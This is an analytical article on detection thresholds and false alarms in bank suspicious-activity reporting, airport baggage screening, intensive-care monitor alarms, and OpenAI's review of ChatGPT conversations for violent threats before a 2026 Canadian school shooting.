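If the 4% median held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. The reviewers are the second stage of screening, as in the two-stage screens used in computer security, and investigators are a third.

Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.19 million of the 4.1 million SARs in calendar 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Casinos, securities brokers, money transmitters and others filed the rest. The three-month difference in reporting years is too small to explain the gap between this total and FinCEN's 4.8 million, so the two totals probably include different things.

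Nobody knows the base rate, meaning the share of transactions that involve money laundering. A much-quoted estimate from 1998 puts laundering at 2 to 5% of world GDP, but the share of transactions must be far smaller, because the total value of payments is many times GDP.

Italy's financial intelligence unit analyses reports before passing them on. In 2012 it dismissed about 5% of the reports it received and left about 7.5% unanalysed, according to *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022). In the American figures, by contrast, 96% of reports appear to be false alarms. Most of this difference probably comes from what each country counts. An Italian report counts as justified if an analyst finds no reason to drop it, while an American one counts only if it leads an investigator to contact the bank.

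### Why an unused report may still be right

The 4% figure leaves out SARs that an investigator reads in the database without needing anything more from the bank, and SARs that become useful in cases that began elsewhere. The criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, searched the database in 94% of its cases in fiscal 2025. The main subject had a SAR on file in about 71% of the investigations it opened, though only about 10% of those investigations started from a SAR.

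Agencies also have limited staff. If banks send 1,000 correct reports and investigators have time for 100, the other 900 are still true alerts. A report that nobody investigates is never confirmed or ruled out. When an investigation ends without charges, the customer may have been innocent or the evidence may have been too weak.

FinCEN's own evidence has the opposite weakness, because it starts from cases and looks back for reports. The 71% resembles a detection rate, but only for suspects the IRS chose to investigate, and it does not measure precision. It would rise to 100% if banks filed a SAR on every adult in the country. FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of its database, and 91% found the information valuable for detecting and deterring crime, though FinCEN cautions that the response rate was low.

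Missed cases are just as hard to count. Regulators find some when they examine a bank. In October 2026 the OCC fined American Express National Bank $350 million over weaknesses in its controls, citing about $13 billion in suspected activity that the bank had not reported, according to Newsroom America. That total does not show how much of the activity was criminal.

Banks have plenty of data on transactions but few confirmed answers about which ones involved money laundering. A model trained on past SARs learns which customers reviewers reported, but those customers may not be the ones who laundered money. This is a problem for Danielsson and Uthemann's view that AI generally helps with day-to-day supervision because data are ample.

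### How higher fines can reduce detection

Suppose a transaction has a probability p of being money laundering. Reporting it costs the bank c. If the bank stays silent and the transaction is laundering, investigators uncover it anyway with probability q, and the regulator imposes a fine. The bank saves money by reporting when

p > c / (q × fine)

This is a version of the cost rule from the first section, with the bank's costs in place of society's. A false alarm creates only some paperwork for the bank, so a large enough fine makes it worth reporting even a transaction that looks innocent.

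*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models this choice. The bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it a high or low signal of laundering, and then decides whether to report it. The government sees the report but not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate. Investigating harder is more likely to uncover the truth but costs more, so the government puts the most effort into the transactions most likely to be criminal.

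Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transactions are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is then high for 90 of the laundering transactions and 90 of the 900 honest ones. Suppose also that the government's best effort gives it a chance of discovery equal to the probability of laundering.

If the bank reports only the 180 transactions with a high signal, half of the reports are true. The government investigates each with a 50% chance of success and prosecutes 45 launderers. It puts very little effort into the other 820 transactions, of which only 1.2% are laundering.

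If the bank reports all 1,000 transactions, a report no longer distinguishes one from another. The government has a 10% chance of success with each, so it prosecutes only ten launderers. The chances of discovery add up to 100 in both cases, but here the government spreads them evenly over the innocent and the guilty.

The size of the fine determines which case occurs. The next table assumes that monitoring a transaction costs $10 and reporting it costs $100.

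| Fine for an unreported launderer | What the bank does | Launderers prosecuted (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or very low | Neither monitors nor reports | 10 |
| About $25,500 to $672,000 | Monitors, and reports only high signals | 45 |
| Above about $672,000 | Monitors, and reports everything | 10 |

For fines between those in the first two rows, the model has no solution in which both sides follow a fixed plan. Raising the fine increases prosecutions at first and then reduces them to where they started. The fine in the last row is worse for society than no fine, because the bank pays for 1,000 useless reports.

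The upper limit depends on how hard the government looks for laundering that banks have not reported. If q doubles, the limit halves to $336,000, because the bank is twice as likely to pay. Takáts therefore concludes that when laundering becomes more dangerous, the government should investigate more but reduce the fines on banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States instead increased both investigations and fines.

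Low reporting costs also cause problems. If software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $1, no fine would make the bank both monitor and report selectively, because monitoring would require a fine of at least about $9,300 and selective reporting a fine of at most about $6,700. Takáts predicted in 2006 that technology would probably lower reporting costs, and current language models can draft a report in seconds.

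The model's remedies are to lower the fines, to charge banks a fee for each report, and to promise banks with a good reporting record a period without fines. The fee would make a bank consider that a needless report makes all the others less useful. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole without weakening this effect.

### What the American record shows

US data from the period fit the model. Fines rose steeply from the late 1990s. SARs from banks and similar institutions increased by an average of about 20,400 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 44,500 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. In 2005, FinCEN warned that institutions seemed to be filing reports to avoid trouble with regulators, whether or not the conduct was suspicious, a practice officials called defensive filing.

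But this evidence covers only one country over less than a decade, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. The count includes only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so it leaves out many frauds and drug crimes that SARs helped to solve. The comparison also depends on the amount of laundering having stayed about the same, which nobody could measure well.

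A real SAR also gives the government more information than the model assumes, because it includes a written account of what the bank saw. Millions of reports on other people do little to slow an agent who searches the database for one suspect's name. Excess reports do more harm when investigators are looking for new suspects, because they must choose among reports on people they have never heard of. The model describes that search much better than a check on a known suspect.

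### A test on Italian banks

Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Italy. Until 2009, banks there reported transactions that met standard criteria. A reform that year required them to judge the risk using their knowledge of each customer instead. It was supposed to reduce useless reports without letting more launderers escape.

The study covers 103 provinces from 2009 to 2012. No one can observe how much evidence a bank demands before it reports, so dalla Pellegrina and colleagues estimated it from the number of reports relative to crimes that produce money to launder, such as drug trafficking and fraud. More reports per crime implied a lower threshold. They compared this estimate with the number of reports relative to the volume of bank business, and with police records of laundering relative to the size of the local economy.

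They found that the threshold fell every year and reports increased, while recorded laundering hardly changed. Italy's financial intelligence unit dismissed about 7% of reports in 2008 and 18% in 2009. They conclude that banks had probably begun to cry wolf, raising more false alarms but also missing fewer cases of laundering.

The evidence for this is weak. The number of reports is used to calculate both the estimated threshold and the first measure compared with it, so the two would move in opposite directions almost automatically. The result for recorded laundering is also unclear. According to the paper's text, laundering was lower where the threshold was higher, but the results table shows the opposite, and only one of the table's three versions of the result is significant at the 5% level. If the table is right, a lower threshold went with less laundering, which would support the reform.

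Dismissals are a poor measure of false alarms here, because they also depend on the intelligence unit's capacity. The unit fell so far behind that in 2011 it left 37% of reports unanalysed. The share it dismissed fell to 2.5% that year and was 5% in 2012, below the level before the reform. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues credit the improvement to the unit's new computer system. The drop in misses is only a prediction of their theoretical model, with no data to support it.

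The study also does not test the central claim about fines, since the reform applied to the whole country at once and it does not compare banks that faced different penalties. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), also from Italy, comes closer. It compared banks before and after on-site inspections with banks that had none. Inspected banks filed more reports afterwards, especially if the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to poor reports.

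That result is evidence against the idea that any extra pressure on banks produces useless reports, but it is consistent with Takáts's model. In the model, pressure on a bank that monitors too little makes its reports more useful, and pressure does harm only above the upper limit. Italian banks may have been below that limit. American banks, which face larger fines, may be above it, but nobody has run a comparable test on them.

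### What monitoring costs banks and their customers

Banks bear the first costs of this work. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey spent about $2.4 billion a year on it and on enforcing sanctions, and employed more than 14,000 people to do both. The institute lobbies for lighter rules, so it had a reason to report high figures. Takáts cites an old FinCEN estimate that one SAR takes between half an hour and three hours to complete. For 4.8 million SARs, that is 2.4 million to 14.4 million hours a year, or the full-time work of roughly 1,200 to 7,200 people, not counting time spent on alerts that reviewers close without filing a report.

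A false alarm usually has no effect that the customer can see. Most people never find out that they were mistakenly reported, though one such report, about former Senate majority leader Bob Dole, became public. The harm begins when the bank decides that a customer's account is not worth keeping. Suppose an account earns the bank $150 a year and each alert takes $60 of a reviewer's time. Three alerts a year turn the account into a loss, even if the reviewer clears the customer every time. The threat of a fine gives the bank another reason to close it.

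In Takáts's model, a bank can only report a customer or stay silent, but a real bank can also refuse the customer's business. Higher fines may therefore lead banks to close accounts as well as file more reports. A bank may also turn away a whole category of customers, such as money transmitters or shops that take mostly cash, because that is cheaper than judging each one.

The best measurement comes from the US–Mexico border. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated from a survey that 80% of banks in the region had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money-laundering risk. About the same share had limited or refused accounts for types of customer they considered high-risk (both estimates have a margin of error of 11 percentage points). Some of those customers were no doubt criminals, but the survey could not show how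 many were innocent.

The cannabis trade is legal in many states but has remained a federal crime in most circumstances, so banks must file SARs on any cannabis business they serve. The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025) reports that in roughly 80% of these SARs the bank flags nothing suspicious beyond the nature of the business. These reports carry almost no information, but the rules require them. Another 13% or so record that the bank has ended the relationship. The share of customers who lose their accounts could be quite different, because a bank may file many reports on a customer it keeps.

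Customers may hear more about why they lost an account. In September 2026 regulators confirmed that a bank may tell a customer that a closure or delay could relate to suspected fraud, and may ask where money came from, as long as it doesn't reveal a SAR. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), this restates existing law. An honest customer can then explain where the money came from, which gives the reviewer information that the software lacked.

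### What changed in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have accepted much of the complaint about defensive filing. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (October 2025), issued jointly with the bank regulators, describes several common practices as optional. A bank need not file a SAR on deposits near $10,000 unless it has reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the cash report. After filing a SAR, it need not separately review whether the activity has continued. It also need not record its reasons for deciding against a SAR.

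The document states that it does not change the legal threshold. The café owner's three deposits could still justify a SAR, but only if something besides their size looked wrong. The lower threshold that banks had adopted to be safe may change, however.

The advice on record-keeping may matter more than it seems to, because in Takáts's model a bank is selective only if reporting costs more than not reporting. If a SAR costs $100 and a note justifying the decision not to file one costs $80, the difference is only $20, and the highest fine that keeps the bank selective falls from $672,000 to about $134,000. Dropping the note has much the same effect on the bank's choice as charging an $80 reporting fee, but no one has to pay the fee.

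In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a larger change, which is not yet final. It would set new standards for banks' mandatory programmes against money laundering, which cover policies, controls, staff training and independent testing. In FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), the Treasury criticises past supervision for a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". Under the proposal, banks could move staff and money from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. According to a summary by FinCEN (2026), once a bank had properly established a programme, regulators could take certain actions over how it ran the programme only for the most serious deficiencies. They would also have to consult FinCEN first.

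*FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*, an analysis by the law firm McDermott, describes the test as a "significant or systemic failure". Examples include data problems that seriously weaken a bank's ability to reduce its risks. Minor deficiencies would not automatically count. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, and Morrison Foerster still described the rules as proposals in late October. On 17 November FinCEN added a proposal on banks' checks on their customers. The FDIC (2026) says this proposal would give banks more freedom to concentrate on the greatest threats.

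So the main proposal would not change the threshold for filing a SAR, but it would reduce the expected penalty that enforces it. It resembles the fine-free period that Takáts recommended for banks with a good record, though it would protect a bank for having a sound programme rather than for filing useful reports. The proposal concerns the programme rules, and the separate duty to report suspicious transactions would stay in force.

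Regulators reconsidered a few thresholds for routine records, which cover every transaction above a given size, whether or not it looks suspicious. Along parts of the south-west border, money transmitters and similar businesses must report cash transactions from $1,000 instead of from just above $10,000. FinCEN renewed that order in September 2026 but narrowed it in Texas and New Mexico from whole counties to particular postal districts. In November FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a plan to lower a record-keeping threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

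Investigators are also losing a source of information about who owns US companies, because in August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted those companies from reporting it. An ownership record could have helped show whether an odd payment was a transfer between two honest businesses or a criminal paying himself through a shell company.

Penalties for serious failures are still large. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in just three cases in the 2025 fiscal year. In August 2026 it fined the broker UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its second action against the firm, and the American Express fine followed in October. A compliance officer who reads about these cases may keep filing defensively, regardless of the new rules on minor faults.

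Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, reports a debate over whether the overhaul will make supervision smarter or weaker. In the model, that depends on whether fines are currently above the useful range. If they are, lower expected penalties will produce fewer and better reports. If not, banks may cut back on monitoring, which would also reduce the number of SARs. FinCEN could tell the two cases apart by having investigators fully check a random sample of SARs, to estimate precision, and a random sample of alerts that reviewers had closed, to estimate how many launderers the reviewers let through.

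## Hospital alarms and baggage screening: people who watch for rare events

Reviewers at large US banks close about 24 of every 25 money-laundering alerts, so they spend most of their working day confirming that nothing is wrong. Experiments on baggage screeners and radiologists show that people miss more threats when threats are rare. People also respond less to alarms that are usually wrong. The formulas in the first section leave out both effects because they use a fixed detection rate. Hospitals face the second problem on a large scale, because one intensive care bed can produce nearly 200 audible alarms a day.

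### Why people miss what they seldom see

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for targets in images that resembled baggage X-rays, and varied how many of the images contained one. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, observers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses as targets become rarer the prevalence effect.

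As targets become rare, people seem to demand more evidence before they call something a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on screeners, reports that people miss a larger share of targets but raise fewer false alarms. They also look at fewer objects and decide sooner that an image is harmless. When 98% of images contained a target, observers instead raised more false alarms and took much longer to decide that an image had no target.

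Demanding more evidence is not necessarily a mistake. An ambiguous shape is more likely to be a gun if half of all bags contain guns than if one in 100 does. For the bell curves in the first section, where harmless cases are centred on 0 and threats on 2, the threshold that minimises the total cost of errors is

threshold = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − b)F / (bM)]

where b is the base rate, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is −0.96 when half of the cases are threats and 1.34 when 1% are. An observer who applied this rule perfectly would miss about 0.2% of threats in the first case and 25% in the second. Some increase in misses is therefore what the cost rule recommends.

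People searching for targets probably give too much weight to how often a target appears, relative to the harm of missing it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, but that frequency had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. A screener who behaves this way may set too high a threshold for a very rare, very harmful threat such as a bomb. Ending the search early is harder to defend than demanding more evidence, because the screener may never look at the threat and so have no evidence to weigh.

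Habit and boredom may contribute too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who repeatedly answer "absent" can start to do so too quickly. Letting them correct their last answer recovers many missed targets, but the prevalence effect remains in difficult searches.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested the role of boredom in 60 people who searched for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the images, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. Mind wandering can't explain the whole effect, because people whose minds had wandered took longer to decide that there was no target, whereas people looking for rare targets decide faster. Even the rarest targets in the study appeared in 10% of images,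 far more often than weapons appear in luggage.

### Trained staff miss rare threats too

Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which Wolfe and others had newly trained airport screeners look for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of bags. Threats were common only in the fourth set. The screeners did better on that set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth. But they also learned whether their answers were right only in the fourth set, so the feedback may have helped as much as the extra threats.

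The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer did not become noticeably more common. Six radiologists later read all 100 together. Miss rates were 30% in the clinic and 12% in the later session, according to a news summary, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because a false alarm in the later session would not have sent a healthy woman for more tests.

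Some kinds of threat can also be much rarer than the overall rate suggests. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that there were 78 kinds of item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of the ultra-rare ones. The exact figures may not apply to professionals, but the pattern still matters for Danielsson and Uthemann's supervisor, who must watch for every threat vector, because a person with a long list of threats may in practice search only for the familiar ones.

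Miss rates at real checkpoints are mostly secret. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but that comes from undercover tests in the United States in which testers tried to beat the checkpoint, so it is not the miss rate for ordinary passengers' bags. In *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) write that US screeners worked at the X-ray for at most 30 minutes at a time, though the origin of the limit was unclear. Existing research on how screeners' performance changes over time was sensitive and had mixed results. The team planned a two-hour test with about 240 screeners, but about 10% of the bags would contain threats, so the test would probably understate how often screeners miss threats when threats are very rare.

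### Planting fake threats

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, a system that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. A screener who spots an inserted weapon learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall too low must retrain. The system measures each screener's miss rate, at least for the kinds of weapon it inserts. It may also help screeners find real weapons by making weapons seem more common.

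In 2007, Wolfe and others tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that observers got better at detecting rare targets only when they were also shown bursts of images in which targets were common and feedback was given. The bursts also increased false alarms.

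In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the extra targets through the task instead. Students searched 250 images for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of them. Adding 50 images that all contained a T, with feedback after each, helped them find more of the other Ts without a measurable increase in false alarms. But letters are easier to tell apart than the contents of a suitcase, and false alarms were rare throughout, so the result may not hold for baggage screening.

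In a second experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O. When every inserted target was a T, they found more Ts but no more Os. In a third experiment, inserted targets raised the detection rate from 68% to 76%, although eye tracking showed that people looked at no more items than before. They looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the inserted images, which may explain why the students in the second experiment improved only at finding Ts. An airport that inserts mostly guns may therefore improve its screeners' detection of guns without preparing them for a new kind of bomb. This fits Danielsson and Uthemann's argument that financial crises emerge where supervisors are not looking.

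Training people to recognise harmless objects might help them spot unfamiliar threats. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports that novices who were taught 14 categories of permitted item could then search simulated baggage effectively. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image, though a second reader adds to the cost.

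Accurate feedback alone does not stop people from missing rare targets. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 people judged whether images of skin showed cancer or a harmless mole. Those who received feedback required more evidence before reporting cancer, and missed more cancers, when 20% of the images showed cancer than when 50% did. Feedback may teach people how rare the target is, which is one reason to combine it with artificial targets.

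### How false alarms lead to misses

At many airports, software marks areas of an X-ray image that might contain explosives. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) report in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* that current systems for cabin baggage detect 75% to 90% of bombs and wrongly flag 6% to 20% of bags. Because hardly any passenger carries a bomb, nearly every alarm is false. People who experience many false alarms begin to ignore alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

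False alarms can make people respond later, respond less often, or miss a threat, and these are separate effects. Researchers measure how often people respond by their compliance, which is the share of all alarms, true or false, after which the operator reports a threat. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners and found that they complied less when a smaller share of the alarms was correct. Lower compliance does not always mean more missed threats, because a screener who checks every alarm and rejects only the false ones can have low compliance without missing any threat that set off an alarm. The danger is that screeners will reject alarms without checking them properly.

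Hügli and colleagues recommend giving operators clear instructions when fewer than half of the alarms are true. Axelsson assumed that computer security staff would stop taking alerts seriously when fewer than about half were true. At a real airport, far fewer than half of explosives alarms are true.

The 2025 experiment shows a more direct way for a false alarm to cause a miss. It used results from 99 professional screeners, who searched for bombs, guns and knives with the help of a simulated explosives alarm. When the alarm marked a harmless area in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere, screeners missed more knives. A supervisor who adds a detector for each threat vector should therefore check whether its alarms draw attention away from other threats. In the experiment, 60% of the alarms correctly marked a bomb, so it does not show what happens when almost all alarms are wrong.

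Huegli and colleagues suggest sending flagged bags straight to a second inspection, or telling screeners clearly how to handle them. Sending every flagged bag to a second inspection would prevent screeners from dismissing alarms, but at the false-alarm rates above it would mean inspecting between one bag in 17 and one in five. Passengers would wait longer, and more of them would have their bags opened.

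If staff respond less as false alarms increase, a more sensitive alarm can leave more threats unanswered. In an invented example, a strict setting detects 80% of emergencies and staff respond promptly to 95% of its alarms, so 76% of emergencies get a prompt response. A looser setting detects 95% of emergencies, but staff respond promptly to only 70% of its alarms, so only 66.5% of emergencies get a prompt response. The cost rule still works, but F must also account for the chance that a false alarm leads someone to ignore a later real one.

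### Two and a half million alarms in a month

In an intensive care unit, bedside monitors track each patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. The manufacturer supplies default alarm thresholds, the hospital can change many of them, and the nurse can adjust some for each patient. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every alarm in five adult units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every four minutes for a nurse with two patients.

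Four nurses with doctorates judged whether 12,671 alarms about heart rhythm were true or false. For each alarm, they examined seven electrical views of the heart, known as leads, along with any blood pressure and oxygen signals and, where needed, the medical record. They counted an alarm as false if, for example, the monitor signalled that the heart had stopped but any lead showed a heartbeat. Pairs of nurses who judged the same 300 alarms agreed on 95% of them. The nurses could not classify 15 of the 12,671 alarms.

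| Alarm | Number | True | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and pumps no blood) | 158 | 107 | 32% |
| Heart stopped | 792 | 260 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm that can be fatal) | 3,861 | 502 | 87% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 272 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (usually harmless) | 4,361 | 224 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 40 | 97% |
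| All six | 12,671 | 1,405 | 89% |

One patient produced 5,725 of these alarms. Even if all of them were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false. The nurses examined only moments when an alarm had gone off, so the study gives no miss rate.

Many true alarms were no more useful than the false ones. Guidelines recommend no treatment for accelerated ventricular rhythm, and none of the 4,361 alarms for it accompanied a cardiac or respiratory arrest. An older study by Lawless, which *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* summarises, judged alarms more strictly, by whether they changed treatment. Only 5% of the 2,176 alarms in a children's unit in one week did so. Another 68% were false, and staff had set off 26% by handling the patient or equipment.

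Only about 9% of the false alarms in San Francisco came with a poor signal, so noisy measurement was not the main cause. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one lead clearly showed heartbeats, which the software would have found if it had checked all seven leads. As with benign triggers in computer security, the system had good measurements but did not use enough information to interpret them.

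Unsuitable monitor settings added many more alarms. One patient had a persistent irregular heart rhythm and an average heart rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the hospital's alarm threshold was 130. Nobody raised the threshold or silenced the repeated rhythm alarm, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Monitors can also mistake a pacemaker's beats for a dangerous rhythm unless their pacemaker setting is switched on, and it was on for only a third of patients with pacemakers.

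The most common alarm was for premature heartbeats, which monitors reported 854,901 times that month, although the alarm no longer served its original purpose. Monitors reported these beats because doctors in the 1960s had thought they led to fatal rhythms and treated them with drugs. In 1989 a large trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo, and doctors stopped treating the beats.

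### How strong is the evidence that alarm fatigue harms patients?

Alarm fatigue means staff become less responsive to alarms because they hear so many. In a well-known 2010 case, a hospital patient's heart stopped after several alarms for a low heart rate, and none of the staff on duty recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that the Food and Drug Administration and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, have also attributed deaths to it. The Joint Commission made alarm safety a national goal in 2014.

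These investigations give good reason to think that alarm fatigue can kill, but they don't show how often it does. Investigators start from a death and look back, so they don't see how often staff ignored an alarm and the patient was fine, or whether the same staff would have responded if there had been fewer alarms. They may also blame fatigue for a delay caused by too few nurses, since a nurse who trusts every alarm will still be late to one if two go off at once. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, estimates that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time reacting to alarms.

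Staff can also raise the threshold without telling anyone. Drew and colleagues note that staff may silence an alarm from the central desk without checking the patient, or switch it off permanently. Federal regulators have warned of deaths after staff did this. A hospital that chooses very sensitive settings to avoid misses may therefore end up with no working alarm at some beds.

False alarms also affect patients more directly, by disturbing their sleep and frightening them and their families. Noise consistently scored badly in the San Francisco hospital's patient surveys.

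### Delays, thresholds and combined signals

Many dangerous-looking changes last only a few seconds, so waiting before sounding the alarm can remove a large share of alarms. The next table applies such a delay to the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia in San Francisco. It leaves out one patient whose implanted device ended each episode.

| How long the rhythm must last | True alarms that remain | Life-threatening episodes among them |
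|---|---|---|
| Existing setting (six beats) | 168 | 12 |
| 10 seconds | 25 | 12 |
| 30 seconds | 12 | 12 |

A 10-second delay would have removed 85% of these alarms and kept all 12 that signalled cardiac arrests. A 30-second delay would have removed every unnecessary alarm, but Drew and colleagues considered it too extreme because staff would have lost half a minute in responding to each arrest. A simple count of misses would not include these late responses.

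Other changes look promising on recorded data. In a heart unit, 91% of alarms for changes in one part of the heart tracing lasted less than a minute, too short to meet the usual definition of a reduced blood supply to the heart. A one-minute delay would remove them. An earlier analysis estimated that lengthening alarm delays from 5 to 15 seconds could cut alarms by 70%, but it had no data on patient outcomes. Monitors could also reduce false alarms without a delay by combining signals, for instance by checking every lead and the pulse before signalling that the heart has stopped.

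After the study, the San Francisco hospital silenced its alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm and expected this to cut audible alarms by more than 4,000 a month. Another hospital had given the same alarm its highest priority so that nurses would look at each one. Drew and colleagues saw no reason to interrupt nurses for a rhythm that needs no treatment.

They also propose that monitors suggest thresholds for individual patients. If a patient's heart rate averages 135, the monitor could prompt the nurse to consider raising a threshold of 130. This would make separate thresholds practical for every patient, but it has the same weakness as the rising trend in the credit gap. If a patient slowly gets worse, the suggested threshold will rise too, so the nurse has to decide whether the new heart rate is acceptable.

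Researchers have to test such changes on wards to find out whether they harm patients. In 2014 Drew and colleagues were running a randomised trial of oxygen alarms with a 20-second delay and a threshold of 88% instead of 90%, measuring both the number of alarms and harm to patients. Measuring misses takes a long time, as it does for financial crises, because few patients have life-threatening episodes. The 12 episodes in San Francisco came from only six patients. By the calculation in the first section, a new setting would have to catch 60 such patients in a row to rule out a miss rate above 5%. At the San Francisco rate, that would take the hospital about ten months.

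## ChatGPT conversations and the threshold for telling the police

OpenAI, which runs the chatbot ChatGPT, monitors far more people than any hospital or airport does, for a much rarer danger. Its software and staff look for users who may be planning violence and decide which to report to the police. In June 2025 the company closed the account of a user in British Columbia, Canada, who had described scenarios involving gun violence, but it did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself.

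### One threshold for closing an account, a higher one for a referral

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting. An automated system had detected the account, and staff then reviewed it. They closed the account because the user had broken OpenAI's rules, but they did not refer her to the police because they found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

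According to OpenAI's April policy statement, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software scans conversations for signs of harm, and trained reviewers read what it flags in context. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on. Staff investigate a small number of cases more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

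The cost rule supports having separate thresholds for closing an account and for telling the police. A user who wrongly loses an account can appeal, whereas a mistaken referral can bring police to someone's door. But closing an account prevents much less harm, because it leaves the person as dangerous as before. In this case the user opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising people it has banned, but the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

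The meaning of the higher threshold has changed more than its wording. According to Gizmodo, before the shooting a reviewer had to decide that a user was an imminent threat to others. The April statement still uses the words "imminent" and "credible", but allows for such a risk even if the user has not explicitly discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary says that under the revised criteria OpenAI would refer the account it closed in June 2025.

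The user of that account carried out her attack about eight months after the ban. If her conversations would now qualify, "imminent" must cover dangers that could be months away or have no known date. OpenAI has not defined either word numerically, so its reviewers must use their judgement to decide what meets the threshold, as bank examiners do under the 2026 US rule.

O'Leary also writes that OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which was before the shooting. O'Leary does not say in the letter when the new criteria took effect or whether staff applied them to accounts they had already closed. Checking those accounts would take fairly little work, because the company already has a list of people it banned for violent content.

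### What OpenAI admits and what the lawsuits allege

By late September 2026, the federal court in San Francisco had received 38 lawsuits over the shooting, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). Families filed seven in April, and people who were at the school filed 30 on 2 September. Those 30 accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's public image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The province and the local school board sued on 21 September to recover public money spent because of the attack, including the cost of a new school.

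| Point | What OpenAI has admitted or said | What plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| The first account | Software flagged it, staff reviewed it, and OpenAI closed it without telling the police | The same |
| Advice from staff | OpenAI considered telling the police but found no credible and imminent planning | Safety staff found a credible and imminent threat and recommended telling the police, but leaders refused |
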